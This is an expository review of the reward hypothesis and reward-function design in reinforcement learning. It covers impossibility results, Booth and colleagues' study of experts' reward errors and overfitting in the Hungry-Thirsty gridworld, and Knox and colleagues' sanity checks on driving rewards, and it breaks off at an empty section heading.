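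Whether Sutton's hypothesis is true depends on what a goal is. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) raises the problem by asking what a reward of "7" means. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) start from preferences instead of numbers, treating a goal as a ranking of lotteries over histories. A history is a sequence of observations and actions, much like a trajectory. They prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if the ranking meets five conditions.

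Completeness requires a judgement about every pair of options, though the judgement can be that the two are equally good. Someone who has no view on how an apple compares with a banana violates it. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as a traveller preferring the motorway to the coast road, the coast road to the train, and the train to the motorway. No set of numbers can represent these preferences, because the motorway's number would have to be higher than itself.

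Under independence, mixing two options with the same third option must not change which of the two is preferred. For example, someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate. A limit on an average can break independence, as when a delivery firm wants to make as many deliveries as possible while using no more than 5 litres of fuel a day on average.

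| Daily plan | Deliveries | Fuel, litres |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 14 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 1 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 6 on average | 3 on average |
| Coin toss between B and C | 8 on average | 4 on average |

The firm prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. Both coin tosses respect the limit, so the firm prefers the one that includes B. No single reward can produce both of these preferences. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show why problems with constraints can fall outside the reward hypothesis.

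The crash-penalty calculation in the previous section relies on continuity, which requires that driving and parking be equally good at some level of crash risk.

The last condition, temporal indifference, limits how earlier events can affect the value of later ones. An event may make the rest of the history matter less, but it must reduce every difference in value between possible later events by the same factor. Suppose there is no reduction, and a coin toss will decide between a concert and a dental appointment. A tedious bus ride must come before one of them. The condition requires the person not to care which one, even though the concert is far better, because the chances of the ride, the concert and the appointment are the same either way.

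When all five conditions hold, the value $u$ of an event $t$ followed by a history $h$ is

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the event and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1. The discount may differ from one event to another. A single fixed discount factor, which is what most practitioners use, needs a stricter version of the last condition.

The first four conditions come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Together they make it possible to give every complete history a number whose expected value ranks the lotteries correctly. A designer could then reward the agent at each step with the change in that number. But this reward might depend on everything that had happened since the start, so computing it would in general require a complete memory. Temporal indifference removes this dependence and allows a Markov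 reward, which depends only on the current step.

Bowling and colleagues also cover the case in which the preferences belong to a designer, who may see more than the agent does. They answer the objection that people are irrational by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, and by saying that their proof assumes goals that someone can express rationally. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but a practitioner has to work with what a stakeholder actually says, and those answers can also violate the theorem's conditions.

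### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Some goals are trivial to express as rewards. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if the designer knows exactly which action the agent should take in every state, they can assign a reward of +1 to that action and −1 to any other. In that case, though, there is little need to train the agent, because the designer already has the whole policy.

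Abel and colleagues consider richer goals, such as a set of acceptable policies or a ranking of policies, and prove that for some of them no Markov reward exists. A simple example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take each action in exactly one state.

Suppose a canteen robot serves soup or salad at lunch and again at dinner. The manager wants each dish served once a day, in either order. The state records only which meal it is. Let the rewards for soup and salad be $a$ and $b$ at lunch, and $c$ and $d$ at dinner, with any discount already included in the dinner rewards.

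| Lunch | Dinner | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | Salad | Yes | $a + d$ |
| Salad | Soup | Yes | $b + c$ |
| Soup | Soup | No | $a + c$ |
| Salad | Salad | No | $b + d$ |

The two acceptable days add up to $a+b+c+d$, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable days scored higher than both unacceptable days, the first sum would be larger than the second, so no choice of the four numbers works. In Bowling and colleagues' terms, the manager's preferences violate temporal indifference, because serving soup at lunch reverses the preference about dinner.

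A designer who notices the problem can easily fix it by having the state also record what the robot served at lunch. A reward of 1 at dinner for serving the other dish is then enough. The impossibility therefore depends on how the designer describes the state. However, recording more history makes the state larger. If the reward can depend on the whole history, the number of possible histories it must cover grows very quickly with their length, which is one reason Abel and colleagues concentrate on Markov rewards.

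Tasks like this don't seem to be rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the sets were drawn at random and not from what people want, these results don't show how often a real designer will run into the problem.

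The same paper gives an efficient algorithm, based on linear programming, that either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. The algorithm requires the acceptable policies and the transition probabilities as inputs. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will operate in may therefore be unable to choose a reward that is sure to work.

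### Several aims and one number

Many real tasks have more than one aim. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask when a single reward can rank policies the same way as a rule that combines several rewards. Apart from degenerate cases, it can do so only if the rule amounts to a fixed weighted sum. This excludes rules that maximise the lowest score, count how many scores reach a threshold, or maximise one score once another is high enough.

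Risk aversion causes a related difficulty. Skalse and Abate give the example of a person who prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. If there is only one payoff, a defender of the hypothesis can fix the ranking by scoring the larger prize as 9, to match how much this person values it. But if the payoff builds up over many steps, the value of the next unit depends on how much the agent has already collected, and the reward for the current step can't depend on that total unless the state records it.

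Skalse and Abate also consider the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting point. The agent may never use that option, so its actions alone don't show whether it has obeyed. They prove that a Markov reward typically can't express such instructions.

Biological goals may have a similar form. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that an animal's drives act as minimum requirements, since a surplus of food doesn't compensate for a lethal lack of water, and that no single reward can represent them. A designer could come fairly close to representing them by giving a reward of 1 for every step on which all the requirements are met. But an agent trained on that reward would keep reducing its risk of death indefinitely, whereas an animal that meets its requirements can turn to something else.

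For some people, no gain justifies any additional risk of disaster. This preference violates continuity, and no finite crash penalty can represent it, because the agent will still accept some risk. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that such preferences need a reward with two parts. The agent first compares policies by their probability of staying safe, and uses the ordinary reward only to break ties.

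In one example, an agent in one state gives up a high reward because the other direction is safer. In a second state, both directions are equally safe, so it goes for the reward. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a published response to *Reward is enough*, raises the same concern about safety. It is less clear how many stakeholders put safety strictly first. A passenger who did would never travel for pleasure, because every trip carries some risk. Most people accept a small enough risk, and a large finite penalty can represent their preference.

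Completeness is harder to defend as a description of people's preferences. A patient choosing between a longer life with more pain and a shorter life with less may be unable to say which is better. This differs from finding them equally good, because then one extra day of life would tip the balance, and for many patients it wouldn't. If each treatment is given a single number, either one scores higher or they tie, and neither result represents the patient's view. As *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, accepting the reward hypothesis means leaving out goals of this kind.

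Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, represent such preferences with several numbers for each trajectory. For the two treatments, the numbers could measure length of life and freedom from pain. One trajectory is better than another if it scores at least as high on every number and higher on at least one. If each scores higher than the other on some number, the two are incomparable. Finding the smallest set of numbers that reproduces a person's comparisons is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

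Data on human preferences can't show how often people find options incomparable if they aren't allowed to say so. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) observes that the people who supply preference data for AI systems generally have to choose one of two options. The usual statistical model then explains their choices by a difference between two utilities and, according to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), allows only clear preferences. If patients who can't compare two treatments split evenly when forced to choose, the model will assign the treatments equal utility. A good fit between such data and a single reward is therefore weak evidence that people's preferences are complete.

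### Stakeholders who disagree

Everything so far concerns one person's preferences. Even if each of several stakeholders had a good reward function, the designer would still have to combine those functions.

Skalse and Abate relate the result about weighted sums to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose each member of a group has a utility function, the group has one too, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. A designer who wants one reward for everybody must therefore fix how much each person's utility counts relative to the others'.

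Suppose two neighbours share a robot that can clear only one driveway of snow before work. A clear driveway is worth 10 to its owner and nothing to the other neighbour. A rule that scores each policy by the lower of the two neighbours' expected values gives 0 to always clearing the same driveway and 5 to tossing a coin every morning, so the coin toss ranks first. Under any single reward based on which driveway is cleared, the coin toss earns the average of what the two fixed choices earn, so it can't earn more than both. The designer could add the previous day's driveway to the state and reward the robot for taking turns, but then the designer has chosen a fair arrangement in advance instead of giving the agent the rule.

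Even if everyone accepts a weighted sum, the stakeholders' preferences don't determine the weights. Suppose a robot can clear only one of two neighbours' driveways each day, and each neighbour gives clearing their own a score of 10. Tripling one neighbour's scores doesn't change that neighbour's ranking, but clearing that driveway now adds 30 to the sum and clearing the other adds 10, so the robot clears the same one every day. Interviewing each neighbour separately in more detail wouldn't help, because it wouldn't show how to compare one neighbour's scores with the other's. If nobody decides that openly, the practitioner decides it by choosing the scales.

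Since the right weights for a driving agent vary by region, Knox and colleagues suggest that ideal design might need many reward functions. They also mention an alternative, which is to include the context in what the agent observes so that one function can apply different weights in each region. Either approach makes the disagreement easier to see, but the designer still needs the weights for each region.

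### What a fixed reward is good for

Researchers often have good reasons to take the reward as given. Someone comparing two learning algorithms has to hold the task constant, and a shared reward does that even if it represents nobody's preferences well. An algorithm that is better at maximising a mediocre reward may also be better at maximising a good one. Knox and colleagues say they don't mean to condemn the driving research they criticise, much of which they consider excellent. The mistake is to reuse a reward from such a comparison in a system that people will use, without checking whether it suits them.

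The single Markov reward also has a practical advantage over the alternatives, because efficient methods exist for maximising it. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, including multiple rewards and formulas in temporal logic. None of them can express nearly every objective and also be easy to optimise with current techniques. If the exact alternative is too hard to train on, a designer may reasonably accept a reward that approximates the stakeholder's preferences, provided someone checks how good the approximation is.

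The reward hypothesis isn't to blame for how people use it, either. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* describes the hypothesis's original purpose as organising how researchers think about goals, and Muslimani and colleagues observe that it doesn't address the practical difficulty of designing a reward. At best, it means that a suitable reward exists for each set of well-behaved preferences, but a practitioner needs to know whether a particular reward suits particular people. In the driving example, a crash value of −990 exactly represents the preferences of a passenger who would accept a crash risk of up to 1 in 100. A reward function that uses −50 still misrepresents those preferences, even though a suitable value exists.

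The impossibility results don't bear directly on that question either, because they rule out a perfect reward only for certain goals. The passenger's goal isn't one of them, yet the reward of −50 is still wrong.

Bowling and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that turns a person's preferences between lotteries into a reward, but a practitioner who treats the reward as given has never asked for those preferences.

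## How experts write reward functions, and how often they fail

Most practitioners who have to write their own reward function do it by trial and error. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function this way. Knox and colleagues received descriptions of the design process behind eight driving publications, and all eight described trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses the nickname "graduate student descent" for this practice, a pun on gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

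Knox describes the process as a loop. The designer writes a candidate reward function, picks a learning algorithm, trains an agent and watches what it does. If the behaviour looks wrong, the designer edits the reward and trains again. The loop stops once one reward works with one algorithm, often in one version of the task. That reward may still favour the wrong behaviour in another version, or it may favour the right behaviour everywhere but be hard to learn from with any other algorithm. Booth and colleagues looked for both faults, using thousands of systematically generated reward functions and a study of 30 people.

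### A reward made of four numbers

The task was a modified version of Hungry-Thirsty, a gridworld in which an agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty and scores only on steps when it isn't hungry. Food and water are in two randomly chosen corners, which gives 12 possible layouts, and walls block some moves. On a 4 × 4 grid, the distance between food and water ranges from 3 steps in the easiest layouts to 9 in the hardest.

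A reward function for this task has four weights, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1], in the order [hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither]. The agent's location doesn't affect the reward, so a designer can't reward the agent for walking towards the food. A designer can get a correct reward function just by copying the metric.

The 30 participants came from four US research universities. Seventeen were PhD students, seven were advanced undergraduates, five were research master's students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. The study counted people as experts if they had done research on reinforcement learning methods, used them in research, or passed a course that covered the subject in depth, so "expert" includes people who had never designed a reward for a working system.

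Each participant had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, thinking aloud throughout. They had to train at least three agents before submitting their best combination. Booth and colleagues paid each person $40 and promised another $10 to those whose agents ranked in the top ten on the task metric summed over training. The first 12 participants worked on a 6 × 6 grid. They struggled, so the other 18 got the 4 × 4 grid.

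### How many rewards encoded the task

Booth and colleagues checked submitted reward functions with value iteration, which computes a nearly optimal policy from the rules of the environment. They computed one policy from the participant's reward and discount factor and another from the task metric. They ran both for 100 episodes and called the reward valid for that layout if the two policies scored the same on the metric. The participant's choice of algorithm does not affect this test, so a failure means the reward, together with its discount factor, favours the wrong behaviour.

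| Layout | Valid on the 6 × 6 grid | Valid on the 4 × 4 grid | Valid overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and water in adjacent corners (easiest) | 10 of 12 | 15 of 18 | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| Food and water as far apart as possible (hardest) | 4 of 12 | 10 of 18 | 14 of 30 (47%) |

Of the 30 participants, 16 submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task in at least one layout. The other 14 (47%) submitted one that encoded it in every layout, but because the sample is small, a standard 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 30% to 64%.

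Many of these participants could have watched their agents succeed. The study drew a new layout each time someone trained an agent, and 4 of the 12 layouts are hard because food and water are in opposite corners. If all layouts are equally likely, someone who trains three agents has about a 30% chance of never seeing a hard one.

This pattern supports treating a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants in the situations the designer had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) developed this idea into a method.

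### Weighing states one at a time

Booth and colleagues coded the session transcripts by theme to see how participants arrived at their numbers. Most participants (83%) ranked the four situations from best to worst and gave each a number to match. One of them, P25, explained that "being not thirsty is better than being not hungry" and chose [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1].

Each number seems reasonable on its own. Being hungry and thirsty is the worst state, being neither is the best, and an agent that isn't thirsty can at least eat. But the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, which scores zero on the task metric.

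A rough calculation for the hardest 4 × 4 layout shows why. Suppose the agent eats until it becomes thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and walks back. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step, so it eats for about 10 steps at a reward of 1. It then walks 9 steps hungry and thirsty at −1, and 9 steps hungry but not thirsty at 0.3. The average reward per step is

$$\frac{10 \times 1 + 9 \times (-1) + 9 \times 0.3}{10 + 9 + 9} = \frac{3.7}{28} \approx 0.13.$$

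An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is always hungry. If drinking at every step prevents thirst altogether, it earns 0.3 per step. If it is still thirsty on one step in ten, it averages $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.17$ per step. Both are more than it would earn by leaving.

This approximation ignores discounting, the agent's starting position, the 200-step limit and single steps such as the drink. It also assumes that the agent always gets back to the food before it becomes thirsty again, which makes eating look better than it is. The chance of walking 9 steps without becoming thirsty is $0.9^9$, or about 39%. If the agent turns back whenever it becomes thirsty, it makes about 1.6 failed trips for each successful one, and a failed trip averages 4.3 steps out and 4.3 steps back. The next table gives the average reward per step with and without the failed trips, for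 P25's reward and three others.

| Reward function | Staying at the water | Eating, no failed trips | Eating, with failed trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task metric [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Best-performing reward of Singh and co-authors [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5] | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| P25 [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1] | 0.17 to 0.30 | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| P23 [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1] | 0.45 to 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

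By this estimate, whether the four numbers in P25's reward produce the right behaviour depends on how far apart the food and water are. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 per step. Compared with that, a cycle of eating and drinking gains 0.7 on each of 10 eating steps, or 7 in total, and loses 1.3 on each thirsty step. If food and water are 9 steps apart and no trips fail, the loss is 11.7, so the agent does better by staying at the water. If they are 3 steps apart, the loss is only 3.9, so the agent does better by eating, which is the right behaviour.

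P25's reward function fails because a thirsty step loses so much reward, relative to waiting at the water, compared with what an eating step gains. Giving a hungry agent a positive reward isn't the problem. Every run lasts 200 steps, so subtracting 0.3 from all four numbers leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged. The agent would then earn 0 for waiting at the water and still prefer it. If P25 had changed only the second number, from 0.3 to −0.3, each eating step would gain 1.3 and each thirsty step would lose 0.7, and eating would earn more than waiting even with failed trips.

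Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. One of them, P23, warned that with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". Yet the reward reported for P23 gives 0.5 in that situation, and Booth and colleagues found that it fails when food and water are furthest apart. In the table, P23's reward makes eating and waiting nearly equal until the failed trips are included. A person could understand the problem and still miss it when looking at this reward's four numbers.

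Booth and colleagues consider the neglect of accumulated reward the main cause of invalid rewards in their study. That seems right for P25, but weighing states doesn't always lead to failure. Twenty-five people weighed states and 14 submitted rewards that were valid in the hardest layout, so at least nine must have done both. They may have chosen valid numbers by luck or through testing.

Booth and colleagues cite 2015 work by Knox and Peter Stone in which non-experts who trained an agent with feedback also ignored how reward accumulates. Knox asks whether the word "reward" is part of the cause. In everyday use, a reward is a judgement on something that has already happened, so people naturally ask how good each state is. But an agent trained on the four numbers chooses between long sequences of them.

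### Shaping that nobody needed

Nearly every participant (97%) submitted a shaped reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone. The bonus gave them some reason to do this, because it depended on total performance over training, which favours agents that learn early. But copying the metric would have taken one line and carried no risk of encoding the wrong task.

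Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and only two kept their first. About half pointed to a specific error at least once before making a change. P5, for instance, realised that a large penalty for being hungry and thirsty was discouraging the agent from leaving the water, because it would incur that penalty on the way back. Other changes were less carefully reasoned. P28 reasoned about three of the four situations and then decided to "just assign some arbitrary small value" to the last. P25 had "heard that reward scaling is pretty important", which Booth and colleagues classify as folklore.

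### Rewards that fit one algorithm

A reward function can encode the task correctly and still work badly in training. In the notation of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the best reward function is

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big],$$

where $\mathcal{A}_M$ is a learning procedure that turns a reward $R$ into a policy in the environment $M$, and $F$ scores that policy. Because the learning procedure appears in the formula, a different procedure may have a different best reward.

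Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit when a designer has fitted it too closely to the conditions in which it was tested. Let $D_1$ be those conditions, meaning the algorithm, its settings and the environment, and let $D$ be the wider range of conditions that matter. Write $M(r, D)$ for the average score on the task metric of agents trained on reward $r$ under conditions $D$. Then $r_1$ is overfit to $D_1$ if some other reward $r_2$ satisfies

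$$M(r_1, D_1) > M(r_2, D_1) \quad \text{and} \quad M(r_1, D) < M(r_2, D).$$

To see how much the conditions matter, they gave each of the four weights one of nine values between −1 and 1 and removed rewards that obviously favoured drinking forever, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained agents on each one using Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns Q-values, and ranked the rewards by the total task metric over 2,000 training episodes. They then changed one setting, trained again and compared the rankings.

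They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

| Setting changed | Values compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor | 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate | 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.04 means that two randomly chosen rewards keep the same order about 52% of the time, and a tau of 0.12 means 56%. Knowing which of two rewards did better under one setting therefore barely helps predict which will do better under another.

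The discount factor affects both which policy is best and how easily an agent learns it, so those three comparisons mix overfitting with failure to encode the task. The learning rate, which sets how far each new experience moves the agent's estimates, can't change which policy is best, so its tau of 0.11 is clearer evidence of overfitting. Some of the disagreement could still be noise, since each score is an average over only 10 agents. Retraining under identical settings would show how much, but the published correlations don't include that comparison.

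For the most extreme cases, Booth and colleagues ruled out chance by running 1,000 more trials. In one case, agents trained with the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] and a discount factor of 0.8 spent between 43 and 51 steps of each episode not hungry, averaged over training. With a discount factor of 0.99, the figure was between 2 and 10. This reward is higher only when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, so it encourages almost the same behaviour as the task metric. The poor result at 0.99 is probably a learning problem. An agent that earns −1 at every step has a discounted return of about −5 at a discount factor of 0.8 and −100 at 0.99, so its estimates may take much longer to settle at 0.99.

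Rankings of the reward functions differed even more between algorithms than between settings. Booth and colleagues used a smaller set of 107 reward functions for this comparison, because deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, is slower to train. Participants in the user study had written all 107, and all encoded the task in the easy layouts. The researchers trained Q-learning and three deep methods (PPO, A2C and DDQN) on each function. The rankings under PPO and A2C had a tau of 0.25. The other five pairs ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and with only 107 rewards, none differed significantly from zero.

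The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] scored 232,055 over 5,000 episodes with DDQN, but only 107 with A2C. In 30 further trials, DDQN averaged between about 95,000 and 183,000. A drop was expected because the first result was picked for being extreme, but the average was still far above A2C's score. With both PPO and A2C, the plain task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], was the best of all 107 rewards, so none of the participants' shaping improved on it.

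Overfitting was also common. Booth and colleagues examined the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. They trained DDQN, PPO and A2C agents on every reward each person had tried. They counted a submission as overfit if an earlier reward beat it by at least 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes with any of the three algorithms. By this test, 15 of the 22 people (68%) had overfitted.

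That figure depends on a generous definition. A margin of 20,000 points is 4 of the 200 steps in each episode, and for a person who tried four rewards, the test included nine chances to find a better one. The researchers had also told participants that their reward would be trained with the algorithm they submitted, so fitting the reward to the algorithm was a sensible way to win the bonus. The test doesn't show that participants chose a bad reward for their own algorithm.

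Some of the differences were much larger than the margin. P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, and later submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. Dividing the second reward by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which isn't far from the first. Multiplying a reward by 100 can't change how it ranks behaviours, but it can easily disrupt the training of a neural network whose settings suit smaller numbers.

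Changing the algorithm's settings may be enough to fix an overfit reward, but not one that fails to encode the task. Booth and colleagues suggest defining two rewards, one to state the problem and one to aid training, which the designer can adjust for each algorithm. Knox similarly recommends keeping shaping terms in a separate function and plotting the shaped and true returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the true return falls, the shaping is faulty.

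Overfitting also undermines comparisons between algorithms. Researchers often remove a component from an algorithm to see whether performance drops. If they developed the reward with the component in place, a drop may show only that the reward suited the complete algorithm.

### Beyond one gridworld

All these results come from a single toy problem, a limitation that Booth and colleagues acknowledge. Hungry-Thirsty has an agreed task metric, so they could mark each participant's reward as right or wrong. The same method wouldn't work in the many real tasks where it is hard to decide what counts as success.

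The failure rate could be higher or lower on real projects. Engineers there have more than an hour, can consult colleagues and may have years of experience. But they have to choose the features as well as the weights, often for a stakeholder who can't state a metric. The study's participants had only four numbers to set and knew a correct answer from the start. The study is therefore good evidence that trained people can get an easy reward wrong, but much weaker evidence of how often professionals do.

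Later studies also suggest that experts struggle with reward functions, though none replicates Booth's study. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of finished reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, many of them written by Booth's participants. Each practitioner could see a ranking of 12 trajectories that stood in for an expert's preferences. Without further help, they picked the reward function that trained better agents in 65% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Six of the 11 did no better than chance, although three made no mistakes.

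The researchers had deliberately chosen rewards that differed in scale or ranked states by immediate payoff, so typical pairs might be easier. Participants who spent longer didn't always choose better. One participant said it's "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

In 2026, Muslimani and colleagues moved to Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. They asked 11 practitioners with a master's degree or a doctorate to set eight reward weights. Five worked without an alignment score. As they adjusted the weights, they could see the returns of pairs of recorded landings and which landing in each pair an expert preferred. They made about 50 adjustments each. Agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time on average.

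The standard error of that average was also 0.20. With five success rates between 0 and 1, this is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. Five people are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and because nobody could train an agent during the session, the result applies to tuning weights by hand, not to the full trial-and-error process. Still, these practitioners already had the right features and only had to find the weights.

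Language models can now design reward functions iteratively. A model writes several as code, a program trains an agent on each, and the model revises the most successful one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares systems of this kind and notes that their rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. It also describes a system that produced eight plausible reward functions for a robot that had to press a button. All eight ran without errors, but agents trained on the best pressed the button 89% of the time, while agents trained on the worst never did.

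The comparison also suggests that the people who build these systems have trouble predicting what will help. The researchers tested 30 design choices, some from earlier papers and some their own, across several systems and nine tasks. Only four clearly improved the results. They conclude that choices based on intuition often don't carry over to new tasks and methods, much as Booth and colleagues found for rewards.

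Automated search also needs a score to guide it, and people write that score. Two of the researchers watched recordings of the trained agents and judged whether each had done the task the way they expected. On a benchmark of humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained policies reached at least 75% of the reward supplied with the benchmark, and the raters found all nine unnatural. In a caregiving simulation, a policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

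## Checking a written reward function by inspection

A designer can find many faults in a reward function without training an agent. Knox and colleagues devised eight sanity checks to find them. To apply the checks, the designer needs the reward function, the rules for when a run ends, and rough estimates of how a few imagined runs would go. The checks also work on other people's published reward functions.

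| Check | What to look for | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of behaving instead of an outcome | Put them in a separate function, use a shaping method with a guarantee, or remove them |
| 2. Preference order | Two trajectories that people rank one way and the returns rank the other way | Alter the reward until the two orders match |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The chance of failure at which acting and doing nothing tie | Reset the weights to fit a risk that people accept |
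| 4. Loopholes | Unwanted behaviour that earns more than the same run without it | Remove whatever pays for it |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that people care about and no term measures | Add terms for them |
| 6. Redundant attributes | An outcome that two terms both measure | Leave it in only one of them |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Weights that somebody tuned until the agent behaved well | Tune only the shaping function, or correct how the reward measures outcomes |
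| 8. Incomplete specification | No stated discount factor, time step or ending conditions | Write them all down, with reasons |

A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning to examine it more closely.

Knox and colleagues tried the checks on 19 publications about reinforcement learning for driving. The sample included every such paper they had found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues when the survey began, and some from venues that specialise in driving. They arbitrarily picked 10 of the 19 for close study and wrote to the authors for missing details.

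### Shaping terms

The designer first checks whether each term in the reward measures something people care about or is only advice on how to do the task. Advice counts as shaping, and it passes the check if it comes with a guarantee, as potential-based shaping does, or with a persuasive argument that it is safe.

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used shaping, and another 2 arguably did. Some reward functions penalised the car for leaving the centre of its lane, for steering in any direction but straight ahead, or for having its turn signal on, and another rewarded it for overtaking. One of the two unclear cases rewarded the car for keeping to the right when that lane was free. Some US states require drivers to do this, so the term measures obedience to the law in those states but is only a hint about how to drive elsewhere.

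Eight of the ten closely studied rewards used shaping. None of those eight publications separated the shaping terms from the true reward, and none discussed a guarantee. Two acknowledged the shaping, but only one, on a racing game, described a problem it caused. The cars failed to take the best line, partly because the reward encouraged them to stay near the middle of the track.

A penalty for changing lanes can keep a car beside a hazard, even though it looks sensible because drivers who weave through traffic cause accidents. One highway reward in the audit gives 1 per time step at top speed and subtracts 0.25 for each lane change and 10 for a collision. Its discount factor is 0.99, so the rest of the drive is worth up to 100, and a collision reduces the total reward by about 110.

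Suppose a car in the next lane starts to drift. Ignoring a bonus for overtaking, the agent stays beside it unless moving away lowers the chance of a collision by more than 0.25/110, or about 1 in 440. If passengers dislike sudden swerves, the designer can penalise sideways acceleration instead, which leaves the agent free to change lanes gently.

### Crashing or staying parked

For the second check, the designer picks two trajectories that nearly everyone would rank the same way and compares their returns. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could estimate both returns for 9 of the 10 rewards, but collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth study's simulation. They assumed a 1 km route where the length was unclear and left out discounting.

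| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving, the CARLA simulator's own reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, reward based on speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
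| Town driving along a computed path | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Highway driving | about 670 | 0 | about 1,360 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

Seven of the nine reward functions rank the crash above staying parked. Without the racing game, where a crash hurts nobody, the count is six of eight. Knox and colleagues didn't calculate returns for the nine publications outside the close study, but their reading of those rewards suggested a similar share. The figures in the table come from their appendix, except the one for the crash in the crowd. The appendix lists that figure as −515.71, but its formula gives about −2,342, and only the formula's value fits the results reported later.

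In most of the seven reward functions, crashing halfway earns about half as much as arriving, because the car collects reward all along the road and the penalty for a crash is tiny by comparison. The speed-based reward for town driving adds the car's speed in km/h to its total every tenth of a second, so at 60 km/h the car needs less than 0.2 seconds to make up for the 100-point penalty for hitting another vehicle. The published reward for CARLA, an open driving simulator, multiplies collision damage by 0.00002. That weight would have to be about 25 million times larger for a crash that wrecks the car to score lower than parking.

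Penalties for taking too long make the problem worse. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* describes a car whose path is blocked by a stationary obstacle. If the total penalty for waiting is larger than the penalty for a collision, the agent gets a higher total reward by driving into the obstacle. The roundabout reward in the table has this fault because it subtracts 1 for each second of waiting, for up to 50 seconds, but 10 for a collision, which ends the run.

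### The accident rate a reward accepts

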